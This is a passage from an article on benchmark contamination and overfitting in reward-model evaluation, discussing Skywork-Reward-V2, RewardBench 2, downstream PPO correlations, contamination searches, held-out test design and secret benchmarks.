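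Only the first of these is contamination in the sense used here. A tester could tell them apart by taking new multiple-choice questions, adding the same instruction, collecting answers and repeating the deletion. If the 40M model's score fell just as much on the new questions, the model would be relying on the repeated letters in general. If its score fell only a little, exposure to JudgeBench would be the better explanation.

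Wang says the 40M model "possibly (but not definitively)" trained on benchmark data, and he acknowledges that his test is not a perfect design. Elsewhere he states without qualification that the model is more overfitted than its siblings, which his results don't quite establish.

His other argument is that, on the same preference data, the Llama 3.1 8B version beats the Qwen3 8B version by 6.4 points on average, 13.4 on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench, although Llama is about a year older. The RM-Bench and JudgeBench gaps match the scores of the 40M model, which had extra data. When both versions are trained on the same 26 million pairs, the gaps are 10.2 and 6.6. These are still large, possibly because Llama had already been trained on some of the test material. But a Gemma 2 9B model trained on the same mixture also beats Qwen3 on both benchmarks, so Qwen3 may be a less suitable base.

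Even if leakage caused all of the extra loss, most of the 40M model's progress would remain. It led the v0.2 model from Skywork's first series by 32 pairs before the edit and by 20 after it. The remaining lead could include another kind of leakage, because the edit doesn't change the MMLU-Pro questions, and a model that remembers their answers would still have that advantage.

### What the Skywork team checked

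The latest version of the paper describes two searches for benchmark items in the training data. For the first, Liu and colleagues used the script Lambert had written for the 80K dataset and removed any pair that shared a run of 13 words with the opening prompt of a benchmark item. They inspected the matches and judged about 23% to be false positives.

The second, stricter search looked for shared runs of 5 to 13 words in the answers as well as the prompts, and a large Qwen3 model then filtered out common phrases. The team reports that none of the new matches was real contamination. The model's name dates it to July 2025, so this search probably came after the version of the paper that Wang read.

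If the searches worked as described, the data probably don't contain many exact copies of benchmark pairs. The searches are weaker evidence against reworded copies, which word matching often misses. A contamination search would also miss harmless questions that happen to share JudgeBench's letter-repeating instruction. Outsiders can't repeat either search without the data.

### Reward models that any edit upsets

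A drop in a model's score after test items are edited means more if other models' scores do not drop. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) rewrote RewardBench items in many ways that should not affect which answer is better. Some edits, such as a paraphrase or a typo, preserve the meaning, and others preserve only the ranking of the two answers. All the top RewardBench models they tested were brittle under these minor changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses the same test to compare training methods. It sorts the edits into three families, one of them aimed at code, mathematics and safety prompts, and describes the drops in accuracy as large.

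A reward model that relies on surface features will do worse on a paraphrase of any text, whether or not it saw the original in training. A drop on the edited items therefore cannot by itself show that the whole RewardBench leaderboard rests on memorized items. Wu and colleagues also found that regularization, an extra constraint during training, reduced the problem, and that reward models trained this way led to better outputs when used to align a language model. These results fit ordinary brittleness well. They also mean that brittleness does harm in practice, so a developer should care about a large drop even if no test item leaked.

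Some of the drop may come from the edits themselves. Wu and colleagues used machine-learning models for changes such as paraphrasing and checked the results by hand only on a small scale, so they can't guarantee that every rewritten item means the same as the original. If a paraphrase omits a condition from the prompt, the rejected answer may no longer be worse. A reward model that changes its ranking would then be right, but the test would count it as an error.

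For this reason, comparing the sibling models in Wang's table is more informative than looking at the 13.6-point drop alone. All five models were tested on the same edits, and four of them lost about the same amount.

### New items and harder items

RewardBench 2 gives a second way to check old scores, because most of its prompts were new. Liu and colleagues list 24 earlier reward models, which scored an average of 24 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version, with some large differences between models.

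| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 90.4 | 66.5 | 23.9 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 56.3 | 33.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 75.8 | 18.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 18.6 |

The size of this drop alone doesn't show leakage, because the new items differ from the old ones in two ways that can lower scores without it. The first is the best-of-4 format, which can leave a model's error rate unchanged or as much as triple it, depending on whether its errors fall on the same prompts. The 27B Skywork model's error rate of 6.2% could rise to as much as 18.6%, so the format alone could account for between 0 and 12.4 of the 18 points.

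The rest of the drop must come from harder items, inflated old scores, or both, and we can't tell from the totals how much each contributes. Malik and colleagues designed the new benchmark to be difficult. They added tests such as Precise Instruction Following, on which most of these models score below 50%, and Ties, which has a stricter scoring rule, so even a model whose score on the first version wasn't inflated would score lower on the new one.

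Comparing models that scored the same on the old version removes some of this uncertainty, because they all face the same new format and harder items. InternLM2-20B-Reward and ArmoRM have almost the same RewardBench score, but InternLM2 falls 10 points further on the new version. Its developers trained it on 2.4 million private preference pairs, so its old score may have been inflated.

The other benchmarks do not support the suspicion that InternLM2's RewardBench score is inflated. InternLM2 beats ArmoRM on both parts of PPE and by almost five points on JudgeBench, and neither benchmark shares RewardBench's prompts. If its RewardBench score were inflated by several points, InternLM2 should have fallen behind on these benchmarks too. More likely, RewardBench 2 tests skills that InternLM2 lacks and that the older benchmarks never tested. A low score on a single new benchmark can therefore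 wrongly suggest that a model's earlier score was inflated.

### Do outside models show a looser pattern?

If it holds up, the looser pattern that made Malik and colleagues suspect outside developers of tuning would be more informative than the size of the drop. One problem is that the team's own models are similar to each other. Another is that, judging by the published scores, the difference may be too small to need an explanation.

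Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 scores for 17 of their own models. But three of those models are deliberately bad, trained on data with the preferences flipped, and the worst scores 21.9 on RewardBench and 6.1 on RewardBench 2. A few points that far from the others will raise almost any correlation. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.90 for the remaining 14 models. It is about 0.87 for the 24 outside models that Liu and colleagues list. With so few models, chance alone could easily produce that difference.

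Malik and colleagues drew their comparison from a larger set of models, so it may still show something that these numbers don't. Even a strong correlation would not rule out inflated scores among the outside models, because tuning that raised all their scores by the same amount would leave the correlation unchanged. The published figures are too coarse to reveal inflation of a few points.

### Gains that stay on one benchmark

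An outsider can also check whether a gain on RewardBench appears on other groups' benchmarks. Liu and colleagues did this for 31 of the best open reward models. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, the average score on the newer benchmarks variously rose, fell or stayed the same. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data.

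The clearest case is QRM-Gemma-2-27B, one of several models that other teams derived from the 27B Skywork model by changing the training method.

| Benchmark | Skywork 27B, v0.2 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 94.3 | 94.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 75.3 | 76.7 |
| PPE, human votes | 63.6 | 52.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 61.9 | 54.8 |
| RMB | 69.4 | 53.4 |
| RM-Bench | 67.6 | 65.9 |
| JudgeBench | 66.5 | 57.5 |

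On both versions of RewardBench, QRM looks like a slight improvement over Skywork's model. On four of the other five rows it is worse by 7 to 16 points, and on PPE's votes it scores close to chance. A fault in how the team ran the model could produce scores this low, but only if it affected some benchmarks and not others. If someone had tuned QRM to the first RewardBench alone, its score on RewardBench 2 should have dropped relative to Skywork's, but it rose. The improvement held on RewardBench 2's new prompts but did not carry over to PPE or RMB.

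Correlations between benchmarks also depend heavily on the choice of models. Liu and colleagues find almost no correlation (0.03) between scores on PPE's human votes and on RewardBench 2, while Malik and colleagues find a correlation of 0.89 for the same two benchmarks. Malik and colleagues' three deliberately bad models again account for much of the gap, and without them their correlation drops to about 0.46. Both teams' figures are accurate. Any benchmark can separate a broken reward model from a working one, but two benchmarks may well rank two good models differently.

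### Best-of-N results

The most direct test of a reward model is to use it. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results. Squaring this gives 0.76, so the scores account for about three quarters of the variation in the results.

The benchmark's ability to predict the results is less impressive than it sounds, because picking one right answer out of four is almost the same task as picking a good one out of 16.

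Malik and colleagues also chose Tulu 3 8B SFT to write the 16 answers partly because it is weak. The stronger models they tried often gave mostly right answers, which left the reward model little to choose between, and results on different tasks stopped correlating. Using a weak model was a reasonable way to get a clear signal, but a developer who samples from a strong one may find that the choice of reward model matters less and that the benchmark score predicts results less well than the 0.87 suggests.

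The questions in the best-of-16 test come from public sets such as GSM8K and MATH. The team had screened RewardBench 2 for overlap with such sets, so the correlation does not come from the same prompts appearing in both the benchmark and the test. But a reward model whose base model has memorized GSM8K answers would still have an advantage on that task. A downstream test can expose leakage only if its questions are new too.

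### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives a very different picture. The table shows six of the 17 runs by Malik and colleagues, in which the policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 before training. (The scores come from one table in the paper, and another gives slightly different values for RewardBench 2.)

| Base of reward model | Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
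|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 88.9 | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 85.9 | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 87.1 | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 78.8 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, high learning rate, three passes | 77.0 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, preferences flipped | 21.9 | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

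The Llama-based reward model had the best scores on both benchmarks and in best-of-16 sampling, but training with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. The reward model that scored 49.8 improved the policy by 6.1 points. Malik and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the Llama-based reward model and the policy having different base models. They found a smaller negative effect when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used for PPO.

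Across all 17 runs, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is about 0.72, but it falls to about −0.72 without the three bad reward models. The positive correlation shows only that training with a reward model whose preferences are reversed predictably produces a poor policy. The correlation turns negative without those models because the remaining high scorers include the mismatched Llama-based models. Among the nine well-matched models with decent scores, benchmark scores and PPO results are barely related, and the policies all finish within 1.2 points of each other.

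The third and fourth rows of the table are a simpler comparison, because both reward models have the same base and learning rate and were trained for one pass over the data. Training on the Skywork data instead of the Tulu data raised the RewardBench score by 8.3 points. Overlap between the Skywork data and RewardBench's prompts might explain some of that gain, but it can't easily explain the 5.8-point rise on RewardBench 2. Yet the higher-scoring model did 4.4 points worse in best-of-16 sampling and a point worse after PPO. Choosing training data by either benchmark would have led to the less useful reward model, even if no test items had leaked.

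Accuracy can mislead in this way because it records only which answer scores higher. Suppose one reward model scores a good answer at 1.01 and a bad one at 1.00, and another scores them at 2 and 0. They have the same accuracy, but the first gives PPO almost no signal to learn from unless the developer rescales the scores. Malik and colleagues cite research that found that the variance of the scores matters for reinforcement learning, as well as accuracy. PPO also changes the policy during training, so the reward model soon scores answers unlike any in the benchmark, and a consistent error on those answers can misdirect the training.

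Liu and colleagues cite several studies that reached a similar view about the first RewardBench, including *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024). They say these studies found weak and sometimes inverse relations between RewardBench scores and results in best-of-N sampling or policy training. An inverse relation doesn't necessarily mean that developers have gamed the benchmark. In the 17 runs, the correlation between RewardBench scores and PPO results is about −0.81 when the three bad reward models are left out, but lineage explains most of it.

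### The missing downstream results for Skywork-Reward-V2

Wang criticized the Skywork team partly for not training any language model with its new reward models. The latest version of the paper adds such an experiment. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, trained them further by reinforcement learning with different reward models, and tested the resulting models on four sets of open-ended chat prompts.

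| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| With the first Skywork series, 8B v0.2 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| With the first Skywork series, 27B v0.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| With V2, Qwen3 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| With V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| The developer's own chat version | 40.2 | 51.2 |

The reward models rank in the same order in both columns, and the V2 models beat the older ones by more than small random differences would explain. This is good evidence that the new training data made the reward models more useful for chat. However, the team chose the prompts from its own preference data, which may favour reward models trained on that data.

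The results also complicate the finding about lineage. The Llama-based V2 reward model produced the best Qwen policy, ahead of the Qwen-based one. The Llama-based model is larger and more accurate, which may have outweighed the mismatch. The two teams also measured different things. Malik and colleagues' nine tasks include mathematics and programming, where a mismatch may do more harm than in open-ended chat.

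Liu and colleagues also compared reward models with human judgments on a private set of preference pairs. The V2 Llama 8B model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. A private set can't have leaked to other developers, but the same team made the training data and the test, so its annotators may have applied the same rules to both.

Neither experiment includes the 40M model. The good downstream results came from the model trained on 26 million pairs, which lost only 7 pairs in Wang's probe. The 40M model's extra 2.8 points on the benchmark average could still be a real gain, and training a policy with each model on the same prompts would be a fair test.

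## Ways to keep development data and test data apart

Doubts about a score usually arise because outsiders don't know which data guided the developer's choices. A team can avoid most of these doubts by setting test questions aside before it starts tuning, and benchmark makers can help by limiting what developers can learn from the test.

### From 2,000 questions to one test score

Suppose a team has trained a verifier to pick the best of eight answers to a mathematics question, and wants to know how often the verifier picks a correct one. The team has written 2,000 new questions and labelled eight answers to each.

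The team first groups questions that are versions of each other, such as translations or the same problem with different numbers. It then assigns each group to development or test without using the labels. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, a 2026 study of models that check claims against evidence, makes this assignment with a hash, a function that turns an item's identifier into a fixed but effectively random number. Anyone can reproduce a split made this way, and new questions can be added without moving the old ones.

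Testing some claims requires splitting the data by a unit larger than the individual question. *RewardAnything* (2025) presents reward models that judge answers by a written principle, so it splits its pool of 200 principles, using 150 for training and 50 for its benchmark. A model can't do well on that benchmark just by remembering the principles it trained on.

Our team puts 500 questions in development and 1,500 in test. If the verifier's accuracy is near 80%, the 95% interval is ±2.0 points with 1,500 test questions and ±2.5 points with 1,000. A team comparing many similar configurations might still prefer an even split of 1,000 each, because a larger development set makes the team more likely to pick the best one.

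Next, the team searches the verifier's training data for the test and development questions. It could use the rule in *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open language models from Ai2. Let $T$ be the number of tokens in a test prompt, and $M_j$ the number of those tokens that lie inside a run of eight shared with training prompt $j$. The test prompt overlaps with the training data if

$$\max_j \frac{M_j}{T} > 0.5$$

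Suppose a 40-token question shares two passages, one of 15 tokens and one of 9, with the same training prompt. The passages cover 60% of the question, so it counts as a match. If they came from different training prompts, no single prompt would cover more than 37.5% of the question, and it would not count as a match. Lambert's script for RewardBench would report a match in both cases, because it needs only seven shared words. A developer's report of no overlap therefore means little unless it states the matching rule.

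The Tülu 3 team acted only when a training set overlapped with more than 2% of the items in an evaluation. It then usually removed the whole set. If that would hurt the model too much and the evaluation was one it used for development, it removed only the matching examples. NuminaMath-TIR, a mathematics set, lost 11.3% of its examples this second way. But a set that matches 2% of a test can stay in full, and several such sets together can match more than 2%. On our team's 1,500 test questions, 2% is 30 questions, so our team should remove every match.

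Word matching misses paraphrases, so some developers add other checks. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) looks for shared runs of 8 and 13 words and also compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For each benchmark question, the program collects the closest training texts. If the verbatim overlap is at least 0.5 or the similarity in meaning is at least 0.75, Claude Opus 4.6 judges whether the pair is real contamination and how severe it is. This method can find reworded questions, but the result depends on the judge and on which texts it is shown.

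The developer should publish the rule and the number of items it removed. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), for example, reports removing 27 of 12,999 training prompts, all 27 from one source. The developer should also fix the rule before seeing how it changes the score. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the 8-gram rule wrongly matched harmful requests to harmless ones in some short prompts, but the researchers kept it because they had chosen it before collecting their data.

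If our team can retrain the verifier, we remove the matching training examples and keep all 2,000 questions. Otherwise, we can drop the matching questions or report the score with and without them. For example, *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) flagged a question if any of five searches found a possible match, and found that its method kept its advantage on the unflagged questions. It also found that some gap between two methods would remain whichever 67 of the 500 questions were removed.

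None of these searches covers the base model's own training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* concludes that developers can't assume a public base model is free of test data. Our team has some protection because it wrote its own questions, provided it wrote them after the base model's training data were complete and didn't adapt old problems.

### Tuning, freezing and testing

The team can now use the 500 development questions as often as it likes. It compares 20 configurations, made up of five checkpoints, each with four ways of combining step scores. The best gets 415 questions right, or 83.0%. If all 20 were equally good and their errors were as similar as those of the image classifiers studied by Mania and colleagues, luck would raise the winner's score by about 2 points on average.

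Before opening the test file, the team saves the chosen weights, the code and any prompts. It also writes down the metric, the baseline, and how it will count ties and unreadable outputs.

Such a record may matter years later. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) re-examines an earlier system that changed an answer to "not enough information" when four models gave that label an average probability of at least 0.23. On 7,890 claims, this rule raised macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) from 49.3 to 54.2 but lowered accuracy from 72.1% to 69.0%. The surviving records do not show whether the developers chose the 0.23 threshold independently of those claims.

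Our team then runs the test once. The verifier gets 1,215 of 1,500 questions right, or 81.0%, with a 95% interval from 79.0% to 83.0%. The old verifier gets 1,170 right, or 78.0%. Because both answered the same questions, the team can make a more precise comparison by counting the questions on which they differ. If the new verifier alone is right on $b$ questions and the old one alone on $c$, the 95% interval for the difference is

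$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

With $b = 120$ and $c = 75$, the gain is 3.0 points, plus or minus 1.8. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would widen the margin to 2.9 points, making the gain barely distinguishable from zero.

If the team instead measured accuracy on all 12,000 individual answers, it would have to account for the similarity between answers to the same question. If the verifier's successes on two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the correct interval is $\sqrt{1 + 7 \times 0.3}$, or 1.76, times as wide as the one from the usual formula.

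Readers should also check what a reported margin covers. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) gives 77.5 ± 0.8 for majority voting over eight answers to each MATH-500 question. The 0.8 is the standard deviation over 20 random draws of answers. It leaves out the uncertainty from having only 500 questions, which has a standard error of about 1.9 points. (For development, the researchers reserve 2.5% of the MATH training questions, or about 190, which is a sound way to tune a verifier without using the test.)

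If the test program crashes, the team can fix it and run it again, noting the change. But if the team changes the verifier because of a disappointing score, the 1,500 questions become development data, and the next version needs a new test.

The final report can be one sentence: "81.0% on 1,500 unseen questions (95% interval 79.0 to 83.0), from one test run, after comparing 20 configurations on 500 other questions." Although the number of configurations doesn't bias a clean test score, reporting it helps readers judge whether the comparison was fair, since a verifier tuned 20 ways has an advantage over a baseline tuned once. It also lets them estimate the possible inflation if the test later turns out not to be clean.

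### When there are too few questions

A team with 300 questions instead of 2,000 might keep 200 for the test and use 100 for development. If it fitted the verifier's threshold and weights on 80 of the development questions and compared configurations on the other 20, one question would change a score by 5 percentage points.

Cross-validation makes better use of the 100 development questions. The team divides them into five folds of 20 questions each. It fits every configuration on four folds, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until it has used each fold once for scoring. It then picks the configuration with the best average score and refits it on all 100 questions. None of these steps uses the 200 test questions.

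The winning configuration's average score is still too high, because the team chose that configuration for having the highest average. Nested cross-validation removes this bias by repeating the selection in each round. The team sets aside one of the five folds, runs cross-validation on the other four to choose a configuration, and scores only that configuration on the fold it set aside. After five rounds, the team has scored every question with a configuration chosen without that question.

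The rounds may choose different configurations, so the average measures how well the selection procedure works, not how good one particular verifier is. The method can also take a lot of compute. With 20 configurations, five outer folds and four inner ones, the team has to fit 400 models before any refitting. Fitting 400 thresholds takes moments, but if each fit took the 64 GPU-hours that Malik and colleagues needed for one pass with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the total would be 25,600 GPU-hours. The method doesn't add any questions either, so with 100 questions the standard error at 80% accuracy is still about 4 points.

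A simpler alternative is to repeat a random split. *SanSi* (2026), which presents a small decision model, calibrates the model's outputs on half of the groups of related test items, measures them on the other half, and averages the results over ten such splits. Keeping related items together prevents direct leakage between the halves. The ten results share most of their items, so they show how much the choice of split matters but are not ten independent tests.

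### Two papers that state what they did

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, try to make existing reward models less sensitive to superficial qualities such as length and confidence by changing only the final layer, which produces the score. They started with the 77,004 pairs in Skywork's cleaned preference dataset and removed those with a matching prompt or a shared run of 13 words. They used 53,678 of the remaining 66,850 for training and 13,172 for validation.

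For each quality, the researchers looked for the edit that changed the rewards most without lowering validation accuracy by more than a fixed amount. They then froze the set of edits and ran the benchmarks. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the average accuracy of five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8%.

For each new dataset, the method chooses among the frozen edits using the answers and their reward scores but not the labels. This avoids leaking labels, though it requires a batch of answers. The search for overlap covers only the data used to make the edits. One of the five reward models comes from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose training data are private, so its starting score could be inflated. However, leakage in its original training can't easily explain why all five models improved after the edits.

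The fact-verification study goes further and splits its 71,291 training claims into 57,293 for training, 7,002 for choosing checkpoints and 6,996 for calibration, which means adjusting the model's probabilities. None of these claims is among the 7,890 used for evaluation. Because checkpoint selection and calibration use separate data, a lucky checkpoint score can't also distort the calibration.

But different claims can concern the same facts. The earlier system's reported results also came from the same 7,890 evaluation claims, so lessons from that system could have influenced the new study even though no claim appeared in both the development and test data.

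*HALT* (2026) checks for shared facts by comparing source pages. The paper uses a verifier to decide when a search program has enough evidence, and it compares the 12,070 Wikipedia pages in the verifier's training data with the pages needed for each evaluation question. The two evaluation sets from other sources shared almost no pages with the training data. The verifier's macro-F1 was 0.940 on one of these sets and 0.930 on held-out data from its training source, so remembering pages is unlikely to explain its performance.

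### New prompts and checks against other tests

Benchmark makers can't control how developers tune, but they can choose prompts that developers haven't seen. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used mostly unreleased prompts and checked them for overlap with twenty language-model evaluations, using the Tülu 3 toolkit. Avoiding overlap matters because a reward model that has seen GSM8K prompts may do well on both GSM8K and a benchmark that borrows them. The benchmark will then seem to predict useful performance when both scores only reflect memorization.

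Naming the toolkit doesn't fully describe the check, because its settings vary. *Optimsyn* (2026) uses it with runs of five words and a threshold of 0.3, while Tülu 3 used runs of eight tokens and a threshold of 0.5. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, the toolkit normally examines only the top 100 search results for each item. That paper compared every pair of prompts instead.

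New prompts can also share a source with training data. RewardBench 2 bases its Safety section on CoCoNot, a dataset about when models should decline requests, and Tülu 3's preference data include 10,983 CoCoNot prompts. A reward model trained on those data may have learned CoCoNot's standard for a good refusal, even if none of its training prompts appear in the test.

### A set of evaluations that the team does not look at

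The Tülu 3 team also kept two groups of evaluations for its language models. It used the development group, which includes MMLU, MATH and IFEval, to choose training data, methods and settings. The unseen group tests most of the same skills with different evaluations, and the team did not look at those scores while developing the models. The team also removed every training set its search found contaminated with the unseen group.

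The most useful result is not the gap between the two groups, since some of the unseen evaluations are much harder. It is whether choices that raised a development score also raised the matching unseen score. To find out, the team removed parts of the training data and retrained its 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training data | IFEval (development) | IFEval-OOD (unseen) | MATH (development) | DeepMind Mathematics (unseen) |
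|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72.8 | 17.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
| Without persona data | 53.6 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 31.8 |
| Without mathematics data | 70.6 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

The mathematics data helped on both mathematics tests. The persona data, which are synthetic prompts written from the viewpoint of imaginary people, raised the IFEval score by 19.2 points but did not raise the IFEval-OOD score. This is most likely because the team had built some of those prompts around the 25 types of instruction in IFEval, and IFEval-OOD uses other types. A developer who looked only at IFEval would have thought the model had become much better at following instructions in general.

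The next stage of training, on preference pairs, had a similar problem in mathematics. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's MATH score by 10.5 points but its DeepMind Mathematics score by only 0.7. The Tülu 3 team thinks formatting is mainly to blame. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the trained models kept using it where DeepMind Mathematics did not require it, so the grading program missed some answers. If so, the models overfit to the test's format, which can happen without memorizing any questions.

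A reward-model team could do the same by developing on RewardBench 2 and not looking at JudgeBench or PPE until the end. Benchmarks that share a prompt pool, such as RewardBench and RM-Bench, would be poor choices for such a split. The unseen test also has to be large enough to show a difference. Tülu 3's unseen coding test has only 148 problems, and the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 11.5% to 7.4% during training, a loss of just six problems.

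The team did not use any of the unseen evaluations to make its choices, but the base model's training data may have included some of them, since several were already public. Unseen evaluations also become less useful as developers use them. For example, RewardBench 2 takes its Precise Instruction Following conditions from IFEval-OOD, so a developer who now trains on IFEval-OOD's types of instruction gains an advantage on RewardBench 2 as well.

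### Flags, openness and the market for lemons

When a leaderboard's owner learns that a model trained on test material, the simplest response is to mark the model's entry. Nathan Lambert, posting as natolambert, did this for reward models known to have trained on Skywork's first dataset. Readers can then see that they shouldn't take the score at face value, but they can't tell from the mark how much the overlap changed it, and only the cases that someone has found are marked.

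An older approach was to leave out the affected result. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) reported that UltraFeedback, the preference data used to train Tülu 2, included prompts from TruthfulQA. It therefore omitted TruthfulQA scores from comparisons with models trained on UltraFeedback. A reward-model leaderboard could similarly recompute every model's score without the matched items.

Both approaches depend on someone knowing what is in the training data. Wang argues in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that this punishes honesty. He compares it to the "market for lemons" that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Suppose half of all used cars are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and the other half are lemons worth $4,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $7,000. If owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they won't sell, so only lemons remain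 and the price falls to $4,000.

In Wang's version, the buyers are people choosing a reward model by its benchmark score. Suppose two developers train on data with the same accidental overlap. One publishes the data, somebody finds the overlap, and the leaderboard flags the model. The other keeps the data private and gets no flag, so that model looks better only because nobody could check it. This gives developers a reason to hide their data, and Wang fears that those who work openly will eventually give up.

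The incentive Wang describes is real, but there is little evidence of how strong it is. Skywork published its first dataset, had it flagged, and then kept its 40 million later pairs private, as Wang's argument predicts. But Skywork is only one company, and Wang notes that developers may have business reasons for secrecy. Reward models also differ from used cars because anyone can run an open-weight model on their own questions before relying on it.

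Wang's first remedy is to label every model as open-source (with published training data), open-weight (with a downloadable model but private data) or closed. Hiding the data would then visibly count against a model too. The label shows only whether outsiders could check the data, not whether they have done so or what they found. A leaderboard could add this information by replacing the flag with one of three entries ("overlap found", "searched, none found" or "cannot be checked"), so that a blank space would no longer look like a clean result.

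### Hidden tests and trust in the host

For the longer term, Wang proposes keeping some benchmark data secret. Developers then can't train on the items or examine their models' mistakes, and can tune only on the scores the host returns.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Thai law, divides its questions into a public validation split, a secret test split, and a reserve of 672 questions to replace the test split if it leaks. Thirteen models scored almost the same on the validation split as on the test split, with a maximum difference of 0.16 points on the benchmark's scale. If a later model does much better on the validation split than on the test split, its developer probably trained it on the validation split.

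A reward-model benchmark could use the same check, but small gaps would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 public and 1,000 hidden pairs and an accuracy near 80%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a gap would have to reach about 3.6 points to be statistically significant. The check would therefore detect training on the public pairs more easily than the mild inflation that comes from choosing among checkpoints.

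The main objection to keeping test data secret is that outsiders can't find wrong labels. For example, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that Epoch AI had to update FrontierMath, its mostly private set of difficult mathematics problems, after an internal review found errors. Outside mathematicians might have found those errors sooner if they had been able to read the problems.

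A public validation split lets outsiders estimate how many labels in the hidden test set are wrong. If the builders divide the items at random, the two parts should have similar error rates, so outsiders who find that 5% of the public labels are wrong can expect roughly 5% in the hidden part. They still can't correct the hidden labels or tell which models the errors favour.

Keeping test data secret also requires trust in the host. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's creation, but Epoch AI disclosed this only after OpenAI had announced its results on the benchmark. The late disclosure doesn't show that OpenAI misused the problems, but readers needed to know about the funding when they judged the results. A host can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test file to prove that it hasn't changed the items, but this can't prove that it hasn't shared them. When a host tests a closed model over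 the internet, it has to send the questions to the developer's servers, so they stay secret only if the developer doesn't keep them.

*LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an exam in which organizers seal the tasks, developers freeze their models in advance, and the organizers run every model with the same program. A developer who sees the questions during the exam can't use them to improve its entry, because the model is already frozen. If the organizers published the tasks after the exam, outsiders could check the labels, but the next exam would need new tasks.

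### Replacing the items regularly

New test items reduce the advantage a model gets from having memorized old ones. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that renews a benchmark for models that answer questions about images. The system finds recent pictures, writes questions about them and checks the answers with software tools. Each update takes one to two hours and costs about $30. Human reviewers found that 96% of the answers were correct.

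A 2027 score on new items can't be compared directly with a 2026 score on old ones. To make them comparable, the host can run some older models on the new version. If they all score about 6 points lower, the new items are probably harder, and a new model's score needs a similar adjustment. This works for models that people can still download, but not for closed models that their developers have withdrawn.

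MMBench-Live suggests that such adjustments are safer for overall scores than for detailed ones. Old and new scores correlated at 0.89 for the models' averages but only 0.52 for individual tasks. Even the 0.89 comes from only six models, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.99. A reward-model developer should therefore be wary of comparing, say, Math scores from two versions of a benchmark.

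New test items may also already be in a model's training data. MMBench-Live's image search accepts pictures uploaded within the past year, and some models will have training data more recent than that. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* applies a stricter date limit, using only benchmarks released no earlier than one month before its base model. This makes it less likely that the base model saw the benchmark's pairs, but it could still have seen older questions that the builders reused. Preference labels are also slower to renew than image questions with checkable answers, because someone has to supply the new preferences.

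### Limiting submissions

Even a hidden test leaks a little information each time the host reports a score. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) discusses how to run competitions and cites the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest whose organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. If 10,000 systems each had a true accuracy of 30% and made independent errors, the luckiest would score about 48%. The actual inflation was probably far smaller because real entries differ in quality and share many errors, but 100 tasks are still too few for that many reported scores.

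A limit on submissions reduces this inflation, but less than proportionally. If a developer submits five equally good models instead of 100, the amount by which chance is expected to raise the best score falls from 2.51 standard errors to 1.16. The limit also has to cover private trials. *LLM Olympiad* cites evidence that developers tested up to 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best. Reporting scores in coarse steps, as the Ladder does, reduces leakage further.

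Limits on submissions don't help a developer choose the right model. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a Kaggle competitor reports that his best entry on the private test scored 0.860 there but only 0.844 on the public part, where his other entries scored as high as 0.856. Choosing by the public score would have discarded his best entry. But he could identify that entry only after seeing all the private scores, so its 0.860 may also be partly luck.

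### What to look for in a reported score

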